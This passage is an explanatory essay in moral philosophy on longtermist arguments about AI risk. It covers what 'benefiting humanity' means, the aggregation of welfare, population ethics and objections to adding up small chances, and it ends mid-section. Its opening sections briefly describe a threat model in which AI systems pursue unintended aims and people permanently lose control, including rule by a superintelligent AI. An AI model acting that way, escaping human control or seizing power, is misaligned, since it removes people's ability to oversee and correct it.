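# The case against speaking for 'humanity': aggregation, whose interests count, and unequal harm in longtermist arguments about AI

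## What does it mean to act for 'humanity', and what is the objection?

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. It differs largely in scale from ordinary planning for a warmer climate or for one's grandchildren. Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025) write in *Essays on Longtermism* that such planning looks decades or perhaps a century ahead, whereas longtermists take seriously the idea that what we should do now may depend on effects thousands or even millions of years away. In the forum post *'Longtermism'*, the philosopher William MacAskill distinguishes a stronger version, on which improving the long-run future is *the* key moral priority of our time, rather than *a* key priority. Strong longtermists hold that effects on the far future largely determine which of our options are best, mainly because so many people could still be born.

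Much longtermist work concerns existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of the value the future could hold. Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* sets out the two best-known definitions. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, writes of threats to humanity's long-term potential, while Nick Bostrom, who introduced the term, refers to "Earth-originating intelligent life" and its potential for desirable development. A tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would also destroy that potential, even if everyone under it lived to old age.

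*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) reports that many longtermists consider artificial intelligence the leading source of existential risk this century. They worry that developers will build systems more capable than people, that these systems will pursue aims nobody intended, and that people will permanently lose control of them. In the worst case everyone would die, though people might instead survive with no say over what happens next. The paper also points out that if the arguments for this risk are weak, work on poverty, global health and climate change looks more attractive by comparison.

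People who write about these risks often write about 'humanity'. Near the start of *The Precipice*, the book that made the subject widely known, Ord looks forward to "heights of flourishing unimaginable today". He is more explicit about whose flourishing he means in a later essay, *Why it's time for a new ethical perspective on humanity* (Ord, 2020), which asks readers to adopt the perspective of humanity itself, including the hundred billion people who came before us, the nearly eight billion then alive and the countless generations yet to be born. More recently, MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, divides the ways of improving the future into 'Surviving' and 'Flourishing', and suggests that if we survive this century, we should expect a future less than 10% as good as the best feasible one. That single percentage represents how the whole future goes for everyone in it.

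People other than longtermists also speak for "humanity". *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) proposes that AI development should put "benefit for humanity as a whole" first, and then asks whether a given model will benefit society or only a small group of individuals. That question is hard to answer without knowing what "benefit for humanity as a whole" means.

### Four readings of 'this benefits humanity'

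The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plural Quantification* (2004) calls a predicate distributive if it holds of some things exactly when it holds of each of them. For example, some apples are on the table exactly when each of them is on the table. Other predicates are collective, such as "form a circle", since people can form a circle although no one person does. "Humanity benefits from AI" can grammatically be read either way, to mean that each person benefits or that the group does.

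Ord openly uses 'humanity' as a collective term. Ord grants that humanity is not a coherent agent and that its members compete and disagree, but replies that this is true of every collective, and that we still speak of a company's interests or a country's priorities. A company's interests can differ from those of its staff, however, as when it benefits from dismissing half of them. In *‘Humanity’*, the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns describes the same difference from a member's perspective. Finneron-Burns expects to live about another forty-three years and to make no scientific discoveries in that time, yet is included in the 'our' when Ord writes of 'our future' and 'our potential'.

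*The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) takes the distributive reading. It argues that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, including AI, and that the mere opportunity to benefit is not enough. Presumably, an increase in the world's total benefit would not be enough either if a billion people got none of it.

The two-way distinction is still too coarse, since a group can benefit in several senses. At least four claims go under the same sentence:

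1. Every person gains.
2. More people gain than lose.
3. Total welfare rises.
4. Humankind survives longer.

Only 'every person gains' is distributive, meaning that it applies to each person individually. A majority, a total and the lifespan of the species are properties of a group, not of any single member.

Welfare here means how well a life goes for the person living it. Some philosophers prefer 'well-being' or 'utility', and *Types of Utilitarianism* notes that the terms typically mean the same thing. Welfare can only be totalled if it comes in amounts that can be compared between people. That is a large assumption, and the examples below make it because the longtermist arguments do. Aggregation means adding up gains and losses across different people to decide what is better or what to do.

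Suppose ten people have welfare 10 each, for a total of 100. A policy gives one of them 30 more and takes 2 from each of the other nine. One person ends with 40 and nine end with 8, for a total of 40 + 72 = 112. Total welfare has risen by 12%, but nine in ten people are worse off. The claim that the policy benefited the group would be true on the third reading and false on the first two. We can't assess it on the fourth, because the example doesn't include how long the group will last.

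Two variations show that the same act can benefit humanity on one reading and harm it on another. In the first, nine people gain 1 each and the tenth loses everything, so the majority gains but the total falls from 100 to 99. In the second, all ten give up 2 each, which lets the group last for one more generation of ten people, who also have 8 each.

| Reading | One gains 30, nine lose 2 | Nine gain 1, one loses 10 | All lose 2, group lasts a generation longer |
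|---|---|---|---|
| Every person gains | No | No | No one now alive gains |
| More gain than lose | No | Yes | Not among those now alive |
| Total welfare rises | Yes, 100 to 112 | No, 100 to 99 | 80 for those now alive, 160 with the next generation |
| Humankind survives longer | Not stated | Not stated | Yes |

The last column is closest to longtermist concerns, and whether its total rises depends entirely on whose welfare is counted. Finneron-Burns gives climate policy as a real example. If climate change is an existential risk (which some dispute), people could lower the risk of extinction by giving up meat, travel and electronics, but this would reduce their own well-being. They could also do the reverse, living better but shortening humanity's existence. Finneron-Burns concludes that the good of humanity and the good of individual humans can conflict, and is unsure which should take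 priority.

If the winner under the policy with the total of 112 could hand over welfare like money, and gave 3 units to each of the others, the winner would end with 13 and everyone else with 11. The total would still be 112, but every person would now have gained. The same total can therefore come from a policy that benefits everyone or from one that transfers welfare from the many to one. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh have a similar worry about AI. They describe a world in which the technology could give everyone a high standard of living but a small set of actors captures the gains. They add that a consequentialist, who judges acts by how good the resulting state of affairs is, would call this a serious moral failing because a much better outcome was available. So someone who judges outcomes by total welfare can also object to that world.

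### Pareto improvements and impartiality

Economists have a cautious test for whether a change is better, called a Pareto improvement, which CORE Econ's *Evaluating outcomes* defines as a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. A change can pass this test even if most people gain nothing. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh describe the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London who developed obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and kept them secret for more than three generations, hiding them under drapery during births. If we ignore any rivals who lost business, the family and their patients gained and nobody lost compared with a world without forceps. The secret forceps were therefore a Pareto improvement, and they raised total welfare, but nearly every woman in a difficult labour got no benefit from them. By contrast, after Nils Bohlin designed the three-point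 seat belt at Volvo in 1959, the company let other manufacturers use the patent without royalties, and the design spread around the world.

The Pareto test cannot rank outcomes when some people gain and others lose, so it cannot settle whether the ten-person policy is good or bad. It will seldom settle large decisions about AI either, since almost all of them have losers, whether the decision is to build faster or to slow down. Nor does passing the test prove that an outcome is fair. An outcome is Pareto efficient when no change could help anybody without hurting somebody. CORE Econ observes that a division of food that leaves some people starving is Pareto efficient as long as whoever eats the rest enjoys it even a little.

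Most longtermists rely on a stronger principle, impartiality, which gives equal weight to equal interests, whoever has them and whenever they live. *Introduction to Utilitarianism* states that a given quantity of well-being is equally valuable no matter whose it is. In the ten-person case, it therefore makes no difference *which* person receives the 30. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* gives the economists' version, a symmetry condition under which swapping two people's positions does not change the value of the outcome.

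The symmetry condition does not require an impartial person to judge the policy by the sum. A rule based only on the worst-off position is just as symmetrical, and it rules out the policy because that position falls from 10 to 8. Someone can therefore oppose the policy without being partial. Defenders of the sum can still argue that equal weight, properly understood, requires addition, but the symmetry condition alone does not establish this.

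### Three objections

Critics of longtermism usually raise several objections together. For example, in *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023), the philosopher Alice Crary argues that longtermists let the number of possible future people overshadow present moral problems, that the climate harms they rank as less urgent fall mostly on racialised and Indigenous groups, and that their abstract method hides injustice. These claims may all be right, but they need different evidence, and a longtermist who answers one has not answered the others.

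**Sums ignore how welfare is distributed.** Total welfare is 112 whether ten people have 11.2 units each or one has 40 and nine have 8 each. This counts against using the sum only if distribution matters in itself. An extra dollar does more for a poor person than for a rich one, but a sum of welfare, unlike a sum of money, already reflects that. Some critics base the objection on the claim that nobody experiences the total, so one person's gain cannot compensate for another's loss.

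Distribution also has to matter *enough*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a way to measure this, which economists developed around 1970. It finds the level of welfare that, if everyone had it, would be just as good as a given unequal outcome. If we value each person's welfare at its square root, so that a further unit counts for less the more that person already has, the ten-person policy is as good as giving everyone about 10.1, slightly better than the original 10. If we use the logarithm instead, which favours the badly off more strongly, the policy is only as good as giving everyone about 9.4, which is worse than the original. So two people who both care about distribution can still disagree about whether the policy is an improvement.

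Neither formula would satisfy Crary, who argues that recognising an injustice requires knowing its history and how social institutions sustain it. No detached calculation of welfare provides that knowledge, however it is weighted. This claim is more radical than the one about distribution. It holds only if the problem lies in the whole project of comparing outcomes by the welfare they contain, so that better weighting could not fix it.

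**The sum covers the wrong beings.** Some critics think longtermists count too many beings by including people who may never exist, while others think talk of humanity counts too few by leaving out animals or perhaps digital minds. Either kind of critic must show that the beings in question do or do not have a claim to be counted, and that correcting the list changes which option comes out best. It can in the table's last column, where the total is 80 without the next generation and 160 with it. In other cases, the same option may come out best on both lists.

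Critics should also check how 'humanity' is defined before objecting that something has been left out. In passages that Convergence Analysis quotes, Ord says that his focus on humanity is not meant to exclude the value of other animals, and that 'humanity' should include any new kinds of moral agent we give rise to. Bostrom likewise denies that the biological species is what we have reason to value. AI makes these substantive choices pressing. If thinking machines replaced us and flourished, humanity in Ord's sense could have survived, but Finneron-Burns, who defines humanity as human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing, would say that it had gone extinct. People who agree that we must prevent 'the end of humanity' may therefore be trying to prevent different events.

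**People who say 'humanity' hide both problems.** This charge is about how people talk, and it succeeds only if a writer establishes one reading of the word and the audience, or the writer, is misled into another. Some relevant evidence comes from *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of United States Senate hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024. It finds that the testimony largely treats the benefits of AI as a universal good, without examining whether a small group might collect most of them. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) goes further, arguing that there is no single set of 'humanity's best interests' for an AI system to serve, since human groups regularly pursue their own ends at the expense of most other people. It suggests that systems built to raise productivity or profits could enrich the top 0.01% of wealth holders while entrenching poverty.

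That argument shows that the gains could be very unequal, but not that anyone was misled. To test for that, a reader can replace 'humanity' with whichever of the four readings the argument supports and see whether the conclusion still persuades. 'AI will raise total welfare, though most people may lose' is less likely to persuade a Senate committee than 'AI will benefit humanity'. If a speaker has grounds only for the first claim but makes the second, the wording makes the case more persuasive than the argument supports. The objection is weaker against Ord, because even a reader who rejects everything he says about future generations can tell exactly whom he means by the word.

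## How does the longtermist case count people who may never exist?

If ten people each give up 2 units of welfare so that their group can last another generation, the change in total welfare depends on whether the next ten people are counted. The main longtermist arguments have the same structure, with far more people in the later generations.

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimates how many potential lives we lose by delaying space settlement. He assumes that our local supercluster has about 10¹³ stars and that each could sustain about 10¹⁰ people. The supercluster could then hold 10²³ people at a time, and each second of delay would lose more than ten trillion potential lives. If those stars instead powered computers simulating human minds, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives per second.

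Bostrom concludes that utilitarians should care far more about safety than speed, even though this argument seems to favor developing technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay we could cause would last years or decades, so whether we settle them at all matters much more than when. He estimates that cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over ten million years.

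The conclusion changes if our obligations are mainly to people who exist already or will exist anyway. On this view, sudden extinction would take an average of perhaps 40 years of life from each of the roughly six billion people alive in 2003, a disaster that Bostrom puts in the same broad range as world poverty, hunger and disease. People alive now might also benefit from the new technology, but only if it arrives before they die of old age. Someone who cares only about people alive now must therefore balance speed against safety, while someone who counts all possible people should always choose safety.

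### The argument of *The case for strong longtermism*

Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, try to reach a similar conclusion from more modest assumptions. The 2021 working paper, which is the source of the figures here, defines strong longtermism as the claim that, in the most important decisions people face today, every option that is close to best overall is also close to best for the far future and brings much larger benefits in the far future than in the near future. The far future starts about 100 years from now, and "benefits" means expected benefits, given what we know when we decide.

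The argument has five steps:

1. A benefit matters equally whenever it occurs.
2. The expected number of future people is enormous.
3. Some things we can do now would predictably change how the far future goes.
4. Per dollar, the best of these do many times more expected good than the best ways of helping people soon.
5. When the stakes are this high and the sacrifice is modest, we ought to choose an option that is close to best.

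The first step is to assume that welfare should not be discounted merely because it comes later. Greaves and MacAskill call this assumption nearly essential. At a discount rate of 1% a year, a life a thousand years from now would count for about one twenty-thousandth of a life today. Most philosophers reject such discounting, though Riedener, in *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation*, argues that caring as much about far-future people as about our contemporaries would make our own lives less authentic and less meaningful.

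Greaves and MacAskill use three estimates of the expected number of future people. The smallest, 10¹⁴, assumes that humanity stays on Earth for about a million years, a typical span for a mammal species, with ten billion lives per century. The middle estimate is 10¹⁸ and the main one is 10²⁴. These are averages weighted by probability, so small chances of a huge population dominate them. A 50% chance that nobody follows us only halves the expected number, while a 1% chance of a trillion people per century for 100 million years adds a hundred times the smallest estimate. Greaves and MacAskill also count conscious digital beings, if such beings are possible and have a moral status comparable to ours.

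One objection to the third step is that the effects of our actions fade, or at least become impossible to predict. Greaves and MacAskill answer that some conditions last for an extremely long time once the world enters them. Extinction is the clearest case. Another is rule by a superintelligent AI that has taken power itself or been given it by a dictator to preserve an ideology. Software doesn't age and is easy to copy, so such a regime might last as long as civilisation does.

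The fourth step compares costs. Insecticide-treated bednets save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100, which Greaves and MacAskill treat as roughly the best that money can do in the near future. For AI, they assume at least a 0.1% chance this century of a catastrophe as bad as extinction or worse, and suppose that $1 billion of well-targeted spending would prevent 1% of such catastrophes. That would reduce the risk by one in 100,000, or one in a trillion for each $100. They then multiply the reduction per $100 by the number of people at stake.

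| Use of $100 | Value in lives, if 10²⁴ people are expected | If 10¹⁸ | If 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bednets (near-future benefit only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Strengthening health systems against pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

On the smallest population estimate, only AI spending does better than bednets. It does 4,000 times better, so bednets would match it only if the assumed effect of the money were about 4,000 times too high. But the AI estimate has the weakest evidence behind it. Greaves and MacAskill say that there is no hard quantitative evidence on the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work, and they rely on surveys of expert opinion and their own judgement. They calculate that if a sceptic put the risk at 0.001% and assumed that $1 billion would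 prevent 0.001% of it, $100 would be worth only 0.001 lives, given 10¹⁴ future people. They call this combination of assumptions unreasonable, but admit that the issue is contentious. So anyone who makes the longtermist case with the smallest population estimate, to avoid speculating about space settlement, still has to rely on a speculative estimate of what AI spending achieves.

The estimate also dates from when the one major foundation with a focus on AI risk spent less than $30 million a year on it. Greaves and MacAskill say they aren't sure their thesis would hold if the world already spent 10% of its income on the best longtermist projects. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney write that the standard arguments establish only a minimal form of longtermism, and that a more expansive form needs further support.

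### What if the risk stays high?

At ten billion people per century, humanity would have to last ten thousand centuries for the total to reach 10¹⁴ people. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that people who think existential risk is very high are not justified in assuming that humanity will last that long, unless they also think the risk will fall.

A simple model shows why. Let each century that humanity survives have value *v*, and let the chance of extinction in every century be *r*. If we survive this century, we can expect 1/*r* centuries in all, counting this one. At a risk of 20% per century, that is five. Now suppose we cut this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to *r* − *fr*. The gain is the extra chance of surviving multiplied by what survival is worth:

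*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*

The risk *r* cancels out because when it is higher, there is more to remove this century but less of a future to protect. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century, and eliminating it is worth one century.

Counting only five centuries of future people, at ten billion per century, greatly weakens the case for AI spending. The total is then 5 × 10¹⁰ lives. If $100 reduces the risk by one in a trillion, it saves an expected 0.05 lives, which is twice the figure for bednets rather than 4,000 times.

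Longtermists can reply that the danger will pass. If the risk is 20% this century but 0.1% in every later one, surviving this century is worth a thousand centuries, and cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth twenty centuries. Even a 1% chance that humanity will reach safety and last ten thousand centuries adds 10¹² to the expected number of lives, enough to make $100 of AI spending worth about one life, or forty times the bednet figure. Wilkinson, in *How to neglect the long term*, cites Thorstad's arguments against a very large expected future but finds a reply by the philosopher Richard Chappell persuasive.

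Still, longtermists need some reason to expect that risk will fall very low and stay there. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen (2023) reports Ord's argument that the present level of risk is unsustainable and so is unlikely to last more than a few centuries. That may well be right, but the dangerous period could end because everyone dies rather than because risk falls.

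### Total, average and critical-level views

The arithmetic so far has counted an additional person being born the same as a life being saved. When $100 of AI spending is 'worth 100 lives', nearly all of those lives belong to people who would otherwise never exist. Whether they should count this way is a question for population ethics, which compares outcomes with different people or different numbers of people.

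Let *u*₁, *u*₂ … *u*ₙ be the lifetime welfare of the *n* people in an outcome, where zero marks the line between lives that are worth living and lives that aren't. Three well-known views then score the outcome as follows:

- **Total view:** *u*₁ + *u*₂ + … + *u*ₙ
- **Average view:** (*u*₁ + *u*₂ + … + *u*ₙ) / *n*
- **Critical-level view:** (*u*₁ − *c*) + (*u*₂ − *c*) + … + (*u*ₙ − *c*)

The critical level, *c*, is the welfare at which adding a person leaves an outcome exactly as good as before. Adding a life below it makes the outcome worse, even if that life is worth living. If *c* is zero, the critical-level view is the same as the total view.

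Suppose we must choose between two futures. In A, the 8 billion people alive now have welfare 50, and nobody comes after them. In B, the same 8 billion people have welfare 49, and 100 billion later people have welfare 40. The table leaves out people who have already died.

| View | Score of A | Score of B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 400 billion | 4,392 billion | B |
| Average | 50 | about 40.7 | A |
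| Critical level of 10 | 320 billion | 3,312 billion | B |
| Critical level of 45 | 40 billion | −468 billion | A |
| Present people only | 400 billion | 392 billion | A |

The critical-level view favors B if the critical level is below 39.92 and A if it is above. This threshold is slightly below 40 because the later lives must also make up for the 8 billion units that present people lose. Someone who sets the level at 38 and someone who sets it at 42 would agree about every choice in which the number of people is fixed, but they would disagree about whether humanity should continue if present people must bear this loss.

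Each of these views has an implication that most people find hard to accept. On the total view, 500 billion people with welfare 1 are better than the 8 billion in A, because their total welfare is 500 billion rather than 400 billion. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this kind of result the Repugnant Conclusion: for any population with excellent lives, some much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better. Ignoring the number of people is no more attractive. *Population Ethics* points out that hardly anyone would swap the present world's billions of people for one person slightly happier than our average.

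The average view can also rank adding miserable lives above adding good ones. Adding 100 billion people with welfare 40 to A lowers the average to about 40.7. Adding one billion people with welfare −10, whose lives are worse than nothing, lowers it only to about 43.3, so the average view ranks this addition higher. A critical level of 45 gives the same ranking, because the good lives subtract 500 billion from the score and the miserable ones subtract only 55 billion. Gustaf Arrhenius, a Swedish philosopher, named this result the Sadistic Conclusion.

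Arrhenius also proved that no ranking of populations can satisfy a short list of conditions that each seem hard to deny. An older, simpler argument illustrates the problem. It starts with a billion people at welfare level 100. The first change raises them all to 101 and adds 999 billion people at 1. This seems to be an improvement, because the original people all gain and the newcomers have lives worth living. The second change puts all thousand billion people at 2. This also seems to be an improvement, because total welfare rises from 1,100 billion to 2,000 billion and everyone is now equal. But if both changes are improvements, a thousand billion people at 2 are better than a billion at 100, which is the Repugnant Conclusion again. We have to accept that conclusion, deny that one of the changes is an improvement, or deny that two successive improvements always make the final population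 better than the first. Arrhenius's theorems use weaker conditions, which are harder to reject.

Mogensen discusses one way for the total view to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. Welfare might have two components, such as higher and lower pleasures, where any gain in the higher component outweighs every gain in the lower one. No number of people with only lower pleasures could then outweigh a single life with higher ones. But the example of A and B would no longer work, because it would not make sense to give each life a single number.

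These results mean that critics of longtermism can't reject the total view just because it has a repugnant implication, and that longtermists can't assume it by default.

### Is it neutral to create happy people?

Many critics prefer a person-affecting view, which says that outcomes matter because of how they affect particular people. On this view, if humanity ends with us, the absence of later generations isn't bad for anyone, because the people who would have followed never exist.

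The main difficulty for such views is the non-identity problem. Each of us came from a particular egg and sperm, so almost any policy that changes when people meet and conceive will change who is born. Bostrom notes that competing actions with significant effects on the future will very probably lead to different sets of future people. In a third future, C, present people keep their welfare of 50 by using up resources, and 100 billion *different* people later live at 20. Nobody in C is worse off than they would have been in B, since the later people in C would not have existed in B. A view confined to present people therefore ranks C above B, even though later people have half as much welfare in C. The same reasoning would excuse most damage to the climate. Some person-affecting theorists avoid this result by matching each person in one outcome with a counterpart in the other, who may be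 a different person, and comparing their welfare. Greaves and MacAskill call these approaches 'wide'.

Another common belief is that creating a miserable person makes the world worse, but creating a happy one doesn't make it better. Philosophers call this the procreation asymmetry. This belief might seem to make extinction desirable, since some of the billions of future people will be miserable and the happiness of the rest wouldn't count in favor of creating them.

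Mogensen argues that this doesn't follow. Suppose one person exists with welfare 5. Adding two people with welfare 1 each does not make the world worse, because their lives are worth living. Then change the newcomers' welfare to −1 and 5. This seems an improvement, since one loses 2 and the other gains 4. If so, the original world can't be better than the final one, even though the final one contains a miserable life. Believers in the asymmetry can therefore accept a future with some misery, but the argument doesn't give them a reason to want that future.

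Neutrality about happy lives is the view that adding a happy person to the world makes it neither better nor worse. The philosopher Kieran Setiya, quoted in *Neutrality about creating good lives* (Steele 2022), says that if neutrality is right, "the longtermist's mathematics rest on a mistake". Katie Steele disagrees because of what neutrality has to mean. Its defenders say that the worlds with and without the extra person are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good. They can't be equally good, because then a world where the extra person has a wellbeing of 4 would be exactly as good as one where the same person has 5, since both would equal the world without that person.

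We can apply this to A and B, using totals whenever the number of people is the same:

- Add 100 billion people at 1 to A. By neutrality, this world is not worse than A. Its total is 500 billion, and B's is 4,392 billion, so B is better than this world. **B therefore can't be worse than A.**
- Add 100 billion people at 40 to A instead. By neutrality, this world is not better than A. It is better than B, because present people have 50 rather than 49. **B therefore can't be better than A.**

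Neutrality therefore leaves A and B incommensurable rather than telling us to choose A. They remain incommensurable even if B is much harsher for present people. If present people's welfare fell from 50 to 10, B's total would still be 4,080 billion, far above 500 billion, so B still couldn't be worse than A. The philosopher John Broome calls neutrality 'greedy' because adding neutral lives can cancel out serious losses. Neutrality thus permits people alive now to lose four-fifths of their welfare, even though a critic might adopt it to protect them.

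Adding future people can cancel gains to present people in the same way. Suppose present people rise to 60, and 100 billion people at 40 follow them, for a total of 4,480 billion. A world with present people at 50 and the later people at 41 has a total of 4,500 billion, and under neutrality it is not better than A. The first world has a lower total, so it isn't better than A either, even though everyone alive now gains 10. Steele thinks this is arguably the most disturbing implication of neutrality, and uses it against Setiya, who says that many people would see a larger gap between world peace and the death of 99% of humanity than between the death of 99% and extinction. Steele replies that under neutrality, even world peace and extinction are plausibly incommensurable.

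A critic could avoid the harsh version of B by denying that large gains to later people can make up for severe losses to present people, even when the same number of people exist either way. But that objection is to how the total handles distribution, and it needs a separate defence. In the abstract of a talk at the Institute for Futures Studies (2022), Steele concludes that critics would do better to challenge the empirical assumptions that make longtermist principles apply to our choices. Thorstad challenges these assumptions with his argument about continuing risk.

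### Would a world without us be worse?

The total view is the usual reason for thinking that extinction would be an enormous loss, but Mogensen points out that this view has to count animals too. Land vertebrate numbers fell by an average of 28% over about forty years, and far more wild animals might live if humans disappeared. If there were enough of them, the total view could favour a world of animals whose lives are barely worth living over a world of flourishing humans, which is close to the choice in the Repugnant Conclusion.

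A positive critical level can reverse that judgement. If the level is high enough to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, most wild animals probably fall below it, even if their lives are worth living. Their existence then makes the world worse, and the human tendency to reduce animal populations no longer counts much against us. A lower critical level for animals would avoid this, but it would bring back the Repugnant Conclusion, with a large enough number of animals in place of people.

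All of this concerns animals that we know reasonably well. Future digital minds could be much more numerous, but Mogensen leaves them mostly aside because it is so hard to predict what their lives would be like. So even someone who is sure of the total view needs to know who else would exist, and how well they would live, before concluding that human survival is good.

### Improving lives that will exist anyway

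Greaves and MacAskill accept that the value of preventing extinction may depend on a controversial population ethics. They reply that AI also threatens futures in which a large population exists whatever we do. If a dictator uses AI to hold power permanently, that affects how well future people live, but may not much change how many of them there are.

The comparison between B and C, which contain the same number of people, supports this reply. B has the higher total, 4,392 billion against 2,400 billion, and the higher average, about 40.7 against 22.2. Any critical level subtracts the same amount from both totals, so it can't change their order. Neutrality doesn't apply, because neither future has extra people. Wide person-affecting views will also tend to rank B higher. Of the views discussed here, only those that don't compare different future people fail to rank B above C, and Greaves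 and MacAskill consider such views implausible for that reason.

Some longtermists now put more weight on improving the quality of a surviving future than on survival. Forethought's *Better Futures* gives a chance of survival above 80% and MacAskill's estimate that a surviving future would have less than 10% of the value of the best feasible one. If we round these to 80% and 10%, the expected value of the future is 8% of the best feasible one. Guaranteeing survival would raise this to 10%, while making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80%. These figures measure only the room for improvement, and we may be able to do much less about the quality of the future than about extinction.

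The reply is less secure when the futures differ in size. Leaving present people aside, suppose a good future has 100 billion people at a welfare of 40, and a bad one has 80 billion at 20. The good future has more people, and they all live better. If neutrality has no upper limit, adding 20 billion people at 130 to the bad future doesn't make it better. But the enlarged future is better than the good one, because both contain 100 billion people and its total welfare is 4,200 billion rather than 4,000 billion. So the good future can't be better than the original bad one. An upper limit on neutrality, at a welfare of 50 for example, would prevent this result, but then adding extremely happy people would make the world better.

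AI scenarios probably don't keep the population even roughly fixed. Greaves and MacAskill expect very large populations whether or not AI controls the future, but their scenarios range from 10¹⁴ to 10⁴⁵ lives, so two populations could both be very large and still differ by a factor of a billion. Much also depends on whether the AI systems that might replace us would be conscious. If they weren't, they would have no welfare, however many there were, and the question would again be whether extinction is bad.

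Without the total view, only part of the AI estimate still applies. The assumed 0.1% risk covers all catastrophes at least as bad as extinction. If only a tenth of them would leave a large population living badly, and spending prevents these as easily as the others, $100 is worth 10 lives on the smallest population estimate instead of 100, which is still 400 times the bednet figure. Rejecting the total view therefore doesn't defeat the longtermist case, but it makes it a case for preventing some AI outcomes, such as permanent tyranny, rather than for preserving humanity as such.

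### From best to obligatory

Even if funding AI safety is the best thing a donor can do, it might not be a duty. Many moral theories allow us to do less than the best, for example by favouring our own children. Greaves and MacAskill reply with their "stakes-sensitivity argument", which holds that we ought to choose a near-best option when a great deal is at stake, the personal sacrifice is fairly small and no serious moral prohibition rules it out. In wartime, for instance, we seem to lose our ordinary moral freedom to enjoy luxuries or avoid danger. They think the argument's conditions hold for the decisions in question, at least for most people in rich countries. They deny that it would justify atrocities for the sake of the future, since serious prohibitions may hold however much is at stake, and another option will nearly always do about as much good without violating them.

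In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen rejects the principle that high stakes make other moral considerations insignificant, and argues that the non-identity problem gives plausible grounds for denying that we must do whatever is best. The argument applies even to improvements that leave the size of the future population unchanged. We usually have a strong duty to help someone because that person will be worse off if we don't. But if we fail to bring about one future and get another instead, no later person in the second is worse off as a result, because they would not have existed in the first. The first future may still be better, but it is less clear to whom we would owe it.

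Greaves and MacAskill respond that the non-identity argument would also count against acting on climate change. Almost all the expected damage will fall on people not yet born, and climate policies also change who those people are, yet governments clearly ought to act. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that non-identity removes every obligation to improve future welfare. But the comparison with AI safety isn't exact, because governments that fail to act on emissions help cause the damage, whereas a donor who buys bednets instead of funding AI safety doesn't cause an AI catastrophe. Someone could therefore think we have a strict duty not to make the future worse and a much weaker one to make it better.

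Another objection is that tiny benefits to a vast number of people can't add up to a duty. Greaves and MacAskill answer with the example of a Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War. One soldier makes very little difference to any other person's prospects but may still be obliged to go. They acknowledge that none of their examples involves giving up the chance to save many identified people, as choosing far-future over near-future spending might.

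## May tiny chances for very many people outweigh a large loss to a few?

The soldier in Greaves and MacAskill's example risks his own life to improve everyone else's prospects very slightly. A donor who funds AI safety rather than medicine does not risk their own life, but leaves some people to die so that each member of a much larger group has a slightly better chance. If we may add up those chances, the total benefit to a large enough group always outweighs the deaths. Some moral philosophers deny that we may add them up, and most of their arguments work even if future people count as much as people alive today.

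### Does anybody experience the total?

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls objected that utilitarianism ignores the separateness of persons. A person can sensibly accept a painful operation now to avoid worse pain later, because the same person has the pain and gets the benefit. Rawls argued that utilitarians extend this reasoning to society, as if all our lives were parts of one life. But if one person has the operation and someone else gets the benefit, nothing makes up for the first person's pain. Robert Nozick made a similar point in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He argued that society consists only of individual people, each with one life to live, so there is no larger being that makes sacrifices for its own later good.

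Few people would deny that nobody experiences the total of everyone's suffering, but they disagree about what follows from it. Someone can accept it and still think, for other reasons, that equal concern for each person requires adding up their suffering. Taurek (1977), in *Should the numbers count?*, rejected adding. "Suffering is not additive in this way", he wrote, because a crowd of people with minor headaches doesn't contain anyone with a migraine.

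Moreno (2022), in *Does longtermism depend on questionable forms of aggregation?*, retells Taurek's best-known case. Six people will die without a drug. Five of them need a fifth of the supply each, while the sixth, David, needs all of it. Most people think we should save the five because that would be better. Taurek replies that it would be better for each of the five and worse for David, and that nobody has a further point of view from which five deaths are worse than one. He would toss a coin to give all six an even chance.

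Numbers can still matter indirectly on this view. If we could save either the five or all six, we should save all six, since this is better for David and worse for nobody. Moreno adds that the six might have agreed on a rule before they knew how much of the drug each would need. If each was equally likely to be the one who needed all of it, saving the larger group would have given everyone a five in six chance of survival, compared with one in two from a coin toss. But this doesn't help longtermists much, because future people can't join such an agreement and people alive now already know which generation they belong to.

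Taurek's view becomes much harder to accept as the numbers grow. Moreno, who defends a version of it, admits that it seems very counterintuitive to deny that 10,000 fatal car accidents are worse than one. Many critics of aggregation therefore look for a view that lets numbers count in some cases but not in others.

### Which smaller complaints count?

One influential source of such views is contractualism, which T. M. Scanlon developed in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). On this theory, an act is right if it is permitted by a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. People may object to a principle only because of what it does to them, and we must consider their objections one at a time.

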